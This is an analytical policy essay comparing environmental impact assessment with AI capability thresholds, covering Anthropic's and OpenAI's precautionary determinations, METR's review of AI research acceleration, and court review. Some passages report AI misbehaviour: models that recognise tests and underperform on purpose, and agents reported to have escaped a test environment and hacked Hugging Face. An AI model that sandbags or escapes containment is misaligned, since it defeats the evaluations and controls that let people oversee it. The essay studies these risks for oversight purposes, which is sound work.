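Some of this may be because companies usually hire the consultants who assess their projects. Jackie Lerner, one of the researchers, said in UBC's *New environmental assessment law is an opportunity to put public trust back* that a project generally won't go ahead if its assessment finds significant impacts. Her colleague Kai Chan proposed that regulators choose the consultants while companies continue to pay them. This arrangement would also suit AI audits.

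The study used a small sample of ten assessments from one province and did not include independent consultants for comparison. Hegmann (2019) published a critique under the same title. Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2019) say in *Response to Critique of “The Insignificance of Thresholds”* that the objections included claims that the paper defamed practitioners and was an attempt to turn assessment into a scientific enterprise, neither of which is about the accuracy of the count.

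AI developers could easily make the same arguments. They could say that a model helps with only one step of making a weapon, that rivals' models already do as much, that the test is unrealistic, or that a different test gives a lower score. Uncertainty is probably the most useful excuse, because there is always plenty of it about a new model. In 2025, however, Anthropic and OpenAI both made decisions that treated uncertainty as a reason for caution.

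### Treating doubt as a crossing

Anthropic's policy in force in May 2025 required the company to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. If it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", apply the stronger safeguards, and check that the model did not also need the next level of safeguards.

To show this, Anthropic had to identify the most likely and most harmful ways to misuse the model, and test whether it had the skills each one required. The tests had to use a version without safety training, and to allow for the tools, further training and expert prompting a realistic attacker could use. Anthropic also had to forecast whether better techniques would raise the scores before the next round of tests. For its threshold on automated AI research, it accepted an easier proof, that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks lasting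 two to eight hours.

A preliminary check determined which models needed a full assessment. A model needed one if its performance had improved as much as it would from a fourfold increase in training compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated since the last full assessment. These triggers are more definite than the 2026 policy's standard of "significantly more capable".

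The rule reverses the burden of proof. This matters in practice because danger is harder to prove than its absence. Anthropic distinguishes rule-out evaluations, where a poor score shows that a model lacks an ability, from rule-in evaluations, which require consistent success on harder tasks and typically a human trial. If safeguards required proof of danger, a developer could delay them by not running the expensive trial.

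Anthropic ran such a trial for Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Uplift (score ÷ control score) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | n/a |
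| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had calculated that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, and all the participants made critical errors. Anthropic still considered this too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The arithmetic supports that decision, because the uplift would have reached 2.8 if the control group had scored 22.5 percent instead of 25, a tiny difference in groups this small.

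Other evidence was also mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned Opus 4 over three days and saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but the model still performed poorly in other key parts. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and left Sonnet 4 under the ordinary ones. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Kaplan said the company was not claiming to know Opus 4 was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

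Ho and Berg largely agreed with the decision but criticised the trial. Five times the control score would be 125 percent, so if the scale stopped at 100, no model could have reached the upper threshold. A written plan is also weak evidence of whether someone could do the laboratory work. Anthropic itself was unsure how uplift in such a trial translates to the real world.

Caution was easier for Anthropic because it had decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next top model before it knew whether the model would need them. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company called the finding unsettled and kept open the option of removing the protections. They have since become routine, and Anthropic also applied them to the later Claude Opus 5, which it treats as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones.

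OpenAI reached a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI acknowledged in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached its High threshold for biological threats. It applied High safeguards anyway because its previous models had been close to the threshold, and several improvements that each looked minor could together push a model over it.

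The test results were again mixed. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, chose ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search. The agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. On 15 hard virology questions, the agent did no better than o3, which usually failed them. Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with the agent thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but it also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

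*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside commentary, notes that the agent scored much like o3 overall and describes the agent as the first case in which OpenAI's argument for safety depended on safeguards rather than on a lack of dangerous abilities. The similar scores may mean that o3, which OpenAI had released in April without treating it as High, was already over the threshold. OpenAI repeated the precaution for its next major model, describing it in almost the same words in *GPT-5*.

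### How much doubt is too much

Taken literally, a cannot-rule-out rule would cover every model, because nobody can completely rule out a dangerous capability. An assessor needs to know how small the remaining chance must be, and that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Let p be the probability that a model is over the threshold. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, in which the company protects a model that did not need it, and M the cost of a miss, in which it leaves a dangerous model with ordinary protection. Treating the model as over the threshold has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because it is a mistake only if the model is really below. Treating it as below has an expected cost of pM. The company should therefore act as though the model is over when

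pM > (1 − p)F,

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a miss costs fifty times as much as a false alarm, the trigger is a probability of 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 percent, that the model is over the threshold. Suppose unnecessary safeguards cost $10 million and a miss costs $500 million. At a probability of 2 percent, the expected cost of a miss is $10 million and that of a false alarm is $9.8 million, so the company should apply the safeguards. A company that is 95 percent sure its model is below the threshold should also apply them, because the remaining 5 percent is well above the trigger.

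The formula counts only the losses from mistakes. But a company would also pay for safeguards when it correctly judges a model dangerous, so M should be the harm those safeguards would prevent minus what they cost.

The trigger depends on who sets it. A company bears nearly all of F, through delays and annoyed customers, but a catastrophe would fall mostly on other people. If the company would bear only a tenth of the $500 million, its own M is five times F and its trigger rises to 1 ÷ 6, or about 17 percent. It could then follow the formula honestly and still leave a model with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous unprotected, while a regulator who counts everyone's losses would require protections.

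F, the harm from a false alarm, also depends on the duty triggered. Building the safeguards early, as Anthropic did, reduces that harm and justifies acting on less evidence. A false alarm does more harm if it causes a long pause, so a duty to stop should require more evidence than a duty to add a classifier.

Nobody can tell a 2 percent chance from a 4 percent chance, but the evidence is often nowhere near that finely balanced. With Opus 4, a trial result just under the line and worried specialists surely left a chance above 2 percent. A more serious problem with such a low trigger is that about 49 out of 50 alarms at the trigger itself will be false. Classifiers will sometimes block biologists' legitimate questions, and staff may start to treat the threshold as a formality. Those harms belong in F, and an assessor who leaves them out will set the trigger too low.

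### When a low score stops reassuring

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p, and two developments have made a low estimate harder to support. First, models now do extremely well on many of the standard tests. By Ho and Berg's count in June 2025, automatically graded question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Models had near-perfect scores on most of the published question sets.

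A poor score on question-and-answer tests is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high score is ambiguous, because answering questions is much easier than making a weapon. Once every new model scores near the top, the tests can't show that any of them is below the threshold. The developer then has to pay for harder tests and human trials, or accept that its model may have crossed the threshold.

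The second development affects low scores too. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. An invented example shows the effect on a determination. Suppose a company starts with a 20 percent chance that its model is over the threshold. Its test gives low scores to 90 percent of models that are really below and to 5 percent of those that are over. After a low score, the chance that the model is over falls to

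(0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 1.4 percent,

which is under the 2 percent trigger. Now suppose that 30 percent of dangerous models recognise the test and perform badly on purpose. The share of dangerous models with low scores rises to 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.05), or 33.5 percent, and the same low score leaves a chance of

(0.2 × 0.335) ÷ (0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 8.5 percent.

The company should now apply the safeguards, although the model's score has not changed.

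A technical fault can produce the same misleading result. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the system apparently changed and began answering after one short reasoning step instead of a long series of searches. Its scores on some tests fell below o3's. SecureBio recognised the drop because it had o3's results for comparison, which is a good reason to run an older model through every test alongside the new one. An unexplained fall should be treated as a failure of the test rather than as evidence of safety.

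### Recording the reasons

A determination is much easier to check when the assessor has to explain it, because critics then have a specific argument to challenge. Requiring an explanation may not stop a bad project, though. In 2008, Canada's Federal Court reviewed the assessment of Imperial Oil's Kearl oil sands mine, which was predicted to emit greenhouse gases equal to 0.5 percent of the country's annual total. The assessors had called the project's effects insignificant without explaining why, given emissions of that size. The court sent the assessment back for an explanation but did not rule that the conclusion was wrong. The assessors provided the explanation, and the mine went ahead.

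Anthropic's 2025 policy required a Capability Report arguing that a model was far enough below a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, then shared it and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deployment. Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results from the public because they are sensitive, though its outside testers receive the complete assessment. Ho and Berg accept part of this secrecy but observe that developers also leave out harmless details, such as the highest possible score in the Opus 4 trial.

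A useful record would give the wording of the threshold, the exact version of the model tested, and all the results, including the unwelcome ones. It would also state how likely the assessor thought it was that the model had crossed the threshold, and how bad the assessor assumed each kind of mistake would be. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit finding should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when they stop being true. For instance, a finding that a model is below a threshold might lapse when the developer gives the model new tools.

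The result of a trial can depend on which version of the model is tested. Anthropic disclosed that the Sonnet 4 group in its trial had used an earlier snapshot of the model, which was probably less capable than the one it released. The company did not expect this to change its finding, and readers can judge that from the scores it published. The Sonnet 4 group scored 42 percent and would have needed more than 70 percent to exceed the 2.8 line.

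## A worked case: Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It had reworded that threshold four months earlier and reported in August that it was still below it. In between, it let an outside group examine its internal records, so outsiders can follow this determination more closely than most others of its kind.

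### The two tests

Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research. Current models are probably best suited to that field, and progress in it could very quickly lead to the dangers in the others.

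The threshold has two tests, and meeting either is enough. The replacement test is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.

The acceleration test concerns the pace of progress rather than the ability of one model. For the test to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

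On 8 July, five weeks before it published a report applying the test, Anthropic settled a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI tools. It decided this would not meet the threshold, because whatever is slowing the rest of the work might keep cancelling out the help from AI. Anthropic wants to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones that then help even more. It acknowledged that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

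### Why double the pace means 81-fold

AI progress compounds, so doubling its pace is not the same as doubling a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, a developer in an ordinary year uses three times as much compute as the year before and gets three times as much out of each operation. Together these are worth a 9-fold increase in scale. Anthropic defines double the rate as two ordinary years of progress in one year, which is

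9 × 9 = 9^2 = 81-fold.

An assessor who doubled the 9 would set the threshold at 18-fold. That is much too low, because a developer reaches 18-fold in a year at only 1.32 times the ordinary pace (9^1.32 ≈ 18).

Doubling the pace of research is also different from doubling each researcher's output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was as good as before, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he is right, the pace may not have doubled, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to write instead of two days may still wait a week for chips, and the result may be useless.

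### August: just under two

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covered the models it had by 15 July. Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that the company merged, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that its leading indicators showed an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". It kept its risk rating at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company was less confident in this rating than before, because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests.

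Anthropic was less definite in private. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the unpublished version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR later calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

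With a 9-fold baseline, 1.97 times the ordinary pace gives

9^1.97 ≈ 76-fold,

against a threshold of 81. In terms of time, a company moving at 1.97 times the ordinary pace needs about 371 days to make two years of progress, and the threshold allows it 365. Nobody can measure AI progress to within six days a year.

"Less than a factor of 2" therefore described the estimate accurately but the evidence poorly. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic did have a reason to describe the result as below 2, since it thought the estimate was probably too high. But under its 2025 policy, which treated a model as over a threshold unless the company could show otherwise, a result this close would almost certainly have counted as over the threshold.

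The next public statement was Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, which describes the model's ability to accelerate research as in line with current trends. This still left open how close the trend was to the threshold, because a model can be in line with a trend that has itself nearly doubled.

### Eleven weeks of outside scrutiny

METR published two reports on 5 November. The broader one is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

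METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before. It could include models that Anthropic had never released, dating each by when most employees could use it. This matters because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at the public models could reasonably see a single jump, with the pace otherwise unchanged.

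The table converts METR's figures into yearly gains, using the 9-fold baseline from Anthropic's example.

| Figure | Multiple of the earlier pace | Gain in one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 81-fold |
| Private indicator, July | 1.97 | 76-fold |
| METR's main benchmark estimate, October | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| Its 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 27-fold to 470-fold |
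| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | 11-fold to 585-fold |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 | 22-fold |

Reading the confidence interval loosely, as a probability distribution centred on 1.9, gives roughly a 40 percent chance that the true figure was 2 or more. The actual uncertainty is greater because, as Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models and method. METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

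The choice of baseline matters as much as the measurement. METR compared the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, which included a rather slow stretch for Anthropic. Suppose, with invented figures, that the index rose 10 points a year in that period and now rises 19, a ratio of 1.9. If Anthropic had once sustained 12 points a year for three generations without AI help, the policy would require a comparison with that rate, and the ratio would fall to 1.6. The lower estimate for all developers is another reason for caution. METR suggested that it could be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

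Considering benchmarks alongside other evidence, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning those with answers a computer can grade. METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. It remains uncertain whether the gains extend to messier work, such as deciding which experiment to try next.

### Proving that AI was the cause

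A doubled pace counts only if AI plausibly explains a substantial part of it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought factors other than AI had played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) rightly calls this estimate tentative. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher described trying many more ideas now that AI could implement them quickly, while another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

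In informal polls answered with emoji reactions, staff also estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight because the measured pace of progress had only about doubled.

An 80 percent share easily satisfies the requirement that AI be a plausible cause. But the policy also brings in causation through the baseline, which is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If the pace has doubled and AI explains 80 percent of the increase, other factors alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old rate. The comparison then becomes

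2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67,

which is below the threshold. An assessor who uses the historical rate as the baseline gets 2 from the same evidence and may find the threshold met. Anthropic's wording supports the stricter calculation, but it then makes the separate condition about plausible causes largely redundant. A drafter should put the question of cause in one place. Putting it in the second condition is more practical, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without Claude.

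### What METR could see and what it could publish

Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, including internal training measures and forecasts for a future model. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked nor was allowed to try the unreleased models for this assessment. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

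METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and the forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

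His reason is better than the usual appeal to commercial secrecy, because publishing a faster way to train models could worsen the danger that the threshold addresses. But it does not justify every omission. Anthropic allowed METR to publish the 1.97 figure in November, so it could presumably have published it in August. A sentence giving the central estimate, the range and the chance of being over the threshold would not reveal training methods to rivals.

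The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was narrower. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also concluded that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

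METR had made a similar criticism in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) accepted the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it, which is the situation the acceleration test is meant to detect.

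### Three versions of the prospectus

The determination came through Anthropic's plans to sell shares. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

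On 9 November the company released its new model, Mythos 5.2, and a more restricted version, Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that they solved two open problems in black hole physics. Anthropic wrote in the accompanying system card that it did not think Mythos 5.2 met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing all the research staff. METR (2026), which had tested an early version in September, also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

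The next day Anthropic amended the prospectus again to say it had determined that it had met the threshold. The reasons it gave were its expectations for later models and how fast its work was advancing overall, not anything it had observed in the models it already had. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as over the threshold.

Zinner points out that the card and the prospectus can both be right, since the card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading. The policy's wording allows this, because Anthropic may "observe or expect" the doubling. Including expectations makes sense because benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after that research has produced better models.

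To illustrate the delay, suppose the pace doubles on 1 January, a new model arrives every three months, and the company needs three models to tell a lasting trend from a lucky jump. It would recognise the doubling at the end of September, after making 18 months of ordinary progress in nine months. With Anthropic's baseline of 9-fold a year, that is a 27-fold gain (9^1.5), compared with about 5-fold (9^0.75) at the old pace.

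But "expect" has no date or probability attached. One assessor might find the threshold met because a doubling is likely by next spring, and another because it is possible by 2030. Zinner observes that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. A more exact rule might apply once a company estimates at least a 25 percent chance of a doubling within the next six months. If the company also had to file its forecast with an auditor, the auditor could check it after the six months.

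Anthropic disclosed its determination in the prospectus, which is an unusual place to publish a safety finding. A company selling shares can be liable for misleading investors about a known risk, and that probably encouraged the disclosure. But a claim that AI is accelerating a company's research can also make the company look more valuable, so investors have as much reason as safety researchers to want the evidence.

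### What followed

Crossing the threshold obliged Anthropic to carry out its own plan for automated research, which includes logging all critical AI development, but did not oblige it to stop. The log is meant to address a problem Anthropic warned of in the prospectus, that people at the company might lose sight of processes that AI was running. Anthropic was still evaluating the implications of the determination and promised further reports. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Since Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, the next is due by mid-February 2027.

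That report will raise a question about the term "highly capable", which Anthropic defines as crossing this threshold. Anthropic must obtain a full external review whenever a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, and its promises about competitors use the same term. If the company met the threshold because of models it expects to build, it is unclear whether any model it already has qualifies. Anthropic could treat the review as compulsory from now on, or argue that the duty begins with some later model. If a company's overall pace can trigger a threshold, the drafter should make the duties apply to the company from the date of the determination, whether or not a particular model qualifies.

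Critics had objected before the change of position. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of its report and Anthropic's policy, thought the company had apparently already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz noted that estimates of the acceleration had been rising for weeks, from at least 1.5 in one of Anthropic's system cards to about 1.7 in another and then METR's 1.9. He gave Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as a condition of getting any report. But he also endorsed the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company to see the rest.

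Mowshowitz (2026) was much harsher about the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accusing Anthropic of gaslighting readers by declining to find the threshold met days after METR had published its estimate. He said Anthropic makes such decisions on "vibes", gathering a lot of data and then making a judgement call, although he thought most of the decisions were good.

The accusation seems too strong, because Anthropic had called its assessment of the model uncertain and reported the crossing a day later. Anthropic was right to ask whether Mythos 5.2 could replace its researchers, and the answer was fairly clearly no. But the acceleration test depends on a trend across several models, so finding that one model does not meet it is nearly meaningless. Readers of the card could easily have concluded that Anthropic was still below the threshold, when the company was about to tell investors that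 it had crossed it.

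## Challenging a determination

An outsider who thinks a determination is wrong needs five things to get it changed: notice of the determination, a record of the evidence and reasons, the right to bring a case, a standard for judging whether the determination was good enough, and a remedy if it was not. Environmental law offers all five, although in 2025 the US Supreme Court made the standard much harder for challengers to meet. People who want to challenge an AI developer's determination usually lack the right to bring a case and often lack most of the record.

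### Suing over a finding of no significant impact

NEPA does not give anyone a right to sue. Challengers instead use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which US courts review federal agencies, and must show that the decision threatens them with a concrete injury that a court could prevent. A hiker who regularly uses a valley can usually challenge a road through it, but objecting to roads in principle is not enough. The general time limit is six years, though opponents of a highway can have as little as 150 days. Under CEQA the limit can be 30 days from the agency's notice of its decision, so a challenger who misses the notice may lose the chance to sue. The permitting act of December 2026 may have changed the federal limits.

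The agency has to produce the documents it had when it decided, and it generally can't defend its finding in court with reasons it thought of afterwards. But challengers now have fewer rules to hold an agency to. The Council on Environmental Quality lists more than a dozen federal bodies that revised their NEPA procedures in mid-2025, after the council withdrew its regulations. Several moved the details from regulations to handbooks or manuals, which are easier to change and harder to enforce.

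If the challenger wins, the judge may cancel the finding and the approval that relied on it, or send the decision back to the agency and leave the approval in place. Stopping construction requires a separate order, which a judge may refuse to issue even when the agency has broken the law.

### From reasonableness to a hard look

In the 1970s, US appeals courts disagreed about how closely to review an agency's finding that a project's effects were insignificant. In *Save Our Ten Acres v. Kreger* (1973), the Fifth Circuit reviewed whether the finding was reasonable. It reasoned that the finding decides whether NEPA's main duty applies at all, and that an agency should not escape that duty with a barely defensible answer. The majority in *Hanly* used the more lenient arbitrary-and-capricious standard, under which a court overturns a decision only if the agency ignored something important or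 reached a conclusion the evidence cannot support. The D.C. Circuit wanted agencies to make a "convincing case" that the effects were insignificant.

The Supreme Court largely settled how courts review such determinations in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989). The Army Corps of Engineers had built about a third of Elk Creek Dam in Oregon when two new documents suggested that the dam might do more harm downstream than expected. The Corps considered them and decided not to write a supplementary impact statement. The justices unanimously applied the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, because judging the disputed facts took technical expertise. When specialists disagree, an agency may rely on its own qualified experts even if a judge finds the others more persuasive.

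Appeals courts soon extended *Marsh* to findings of no significant impact. The Court doubted that the choice between the two standards would matter much, and judges continued to check that an agency had taken a "hard look" at the effects, which meant considering the important ones and connecting its conclusion to the evidence. The FAA, for example, lost a case over the St. George airport because it had never calculated the total noise, not because the judges had their own view of how much noise is too much.

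### Seven County and the Utah railway

The Uinta Basin in Utah produces a waxy crude oil that companies mostly have to move by truck. A coalition of seven counties proposed an 88-mile railway to connect the basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses new lines, wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the railway in 2021. The board mentioned the extra drilling the railway would encourage and the refining of the oil on the Gulf Coast, but did not fully analyse either. Eagle County in Colorado and environmental groups sued, and in 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that these omissions made the statement inadequate.

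In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), all eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for five of them that courts should accept an agency's choices about what to study and in how much depth if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Even a flawed environmental impact statement does not justify cancelling an approval unless the agency might have rejected the project after writing a better one. As the Council on Environmental Quality notes, the Court called this a "course correction" and complained that the National Environmental Policy Act had grown from a modest procedural requirement into a roadblock.

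The Court held that the board did not have to study the oil wells and refineries because they were separate projects that other companies would run in other places, and the board had no authority over them. An agency must still consider distant effects of its own project, such as run-off that harms fish many miles downstream. Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board could not lawfully have rejected the railway over what others would do with the oil. The ruling does not necessarily undo segmentation cases like the Tennessee Gas case, where a single commission had authority over all four projects.

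*Seven County* concerned a full impact statement, but lower courts have also applied it to shorter assessments. In August 2025 the D.C. Circuit let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission assess about 1,000 feet of gas pipe at the Mexican border without studying the Texas pipeline of more than 150 miles that would feed it, because Texas regulates that pipeline. In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected most objections to Willow, a large oil project in Alaska. But it found that the Bureau of Land Management had used a test to choose which alternatives to study and had not explained whether the version it approved met that test. The court told the bureau to provide that explanation and left the approval in place. Agencies can therefore still lose for being inconsistent, but the challenger may gain little from winning.

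Giving every agency the same deference is risky when a mistake could do enormous harm. Before *Seven County*, Tsuda proposed a "bulkhead rule", named after the partitions that stop one leak from flooding a whole ship. If an effect could spread beyond one locality, courts would presume it significant unless the agency rebutted the presumption. Agencies could still risk small, local mistakes and learn from them. A dangerous AI model that people can use anywhere could cause harm far beyond one locality, so a court reviewing a developer's determination would have good reason to defer less than *Seven County* requires.

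### What Kraaijeveld lets EU citizens argue

In the EU, a citizen can challenge the threshold itself as well as a decision that relies on it. *Kraaijeveld* (1996) was about a plan to strengthen a dyke at Sliedrecht in the Netherlands. The plan would have cut a company off from the water it needed for its business. Dutch law required an environmental assessment only for dykes at least 5 kilometres long with a cross-section of at least 250 square metres, and this dyke was smaller.

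The Court of Justice held that member states have some discretion in setting thresholds. A state exceeds that discretion if its threshold exempts practically every project of a given type in advance, unless those projects as a whole are unlikely to have significant effects. More usefully for challengers, the Court held that a person can ask a national court to check whether the state exceeded its discretion. If the state did, the national court must set the rule aside, and the authorities must make sure that someone examines whether the project needs an assessment. The Irish and Austrian rulings on peat and hotels applied the same principle.

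The EIA Directive now also guarantees environmental groups a way to challenge decisions without prohibitive cost. An American challenger has no equivalent argument against a number Congress has written into a statute, except that it is unconstitutional.

### What lawsuits achieve and what they cost

Few US determinations go to court. GAO reported that opponents filed 94 NEPA lawsuits in 2011, when the Forest Service and the Department of Energy alone were completing about 4,700 analyses a year. *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, covers 387 appeals-court cases from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80 percent of them, and the cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the environmental review.

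One reading is that the threat of a lawsuit makes agencies more careful. An official who expects a judge to read the file has a reason to look for the wetland, answer the critics, and move the road if the answer is embarrassing. On this view, the 80 percent is a sign of success, because agencies correct most of the weak findings before anyone sues.

The other reading is that lawsuits lead agencies to produce defensive paperwork. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court blamed "litigation-averse agencies" for taking ever longer to write ever longer statements. IFP's *How the White House Can Reform NEPA* (2025), a think-tank proposal to narrow the law, says the old regulations attracted lawsuits from project opponents. It still recommends a "belt-and-suspenders" approach, in which an agency briefly analyzes an effect it thinks it can lawfully leave out, in case a judge disagrees. The pressure to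 write defensively is probably real if even a proposal for shorter reviews advises agencies to write more than they think the law requires.

IFP also estimates that about 99 percent of environmental assessments end in a finding of no significant impact, and argues that agencies could exclude many of these actions from assessment. But the figure is nearly as consistent with assessments being useful, because agencies often change a project to reach the finding and send the most harmful projects straight to a full environmental impact statement.

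The win rate can't settle the argument because it leaves out findings that agencies improved or padded for fear of a lawsuit. The delay is better evidence for the critics, since even an agency that wins can spend four years in doubt. But the four-year figure overstates the harm, because it includes the time before anyone sued, and many projects go ahead during the case.

Four years is far too long for a dispute over an AI model. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, previewed GPT-5.6 in June and launched GPT-6 Astra in September. If a court took as long to decide a case about a model as one about a highway, hardly anyone would still be using the model by the time it ruled. Challengers would therefore need a decision within weeks, or an order for interim safeguards.

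### California's attorney general

SB 53 makes a large developer's own framework enforceable. Only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty if the developer fails to publish a framework, fails to follow it, makes a false or misleading statement about it, or does not report a serious incident. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. The ban on misleading statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

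*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies the power to check that evidence. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. But the paper concludes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

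*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes one gap in SB 53. When a developer loses control of a model, the law requires an incident report only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, so it did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

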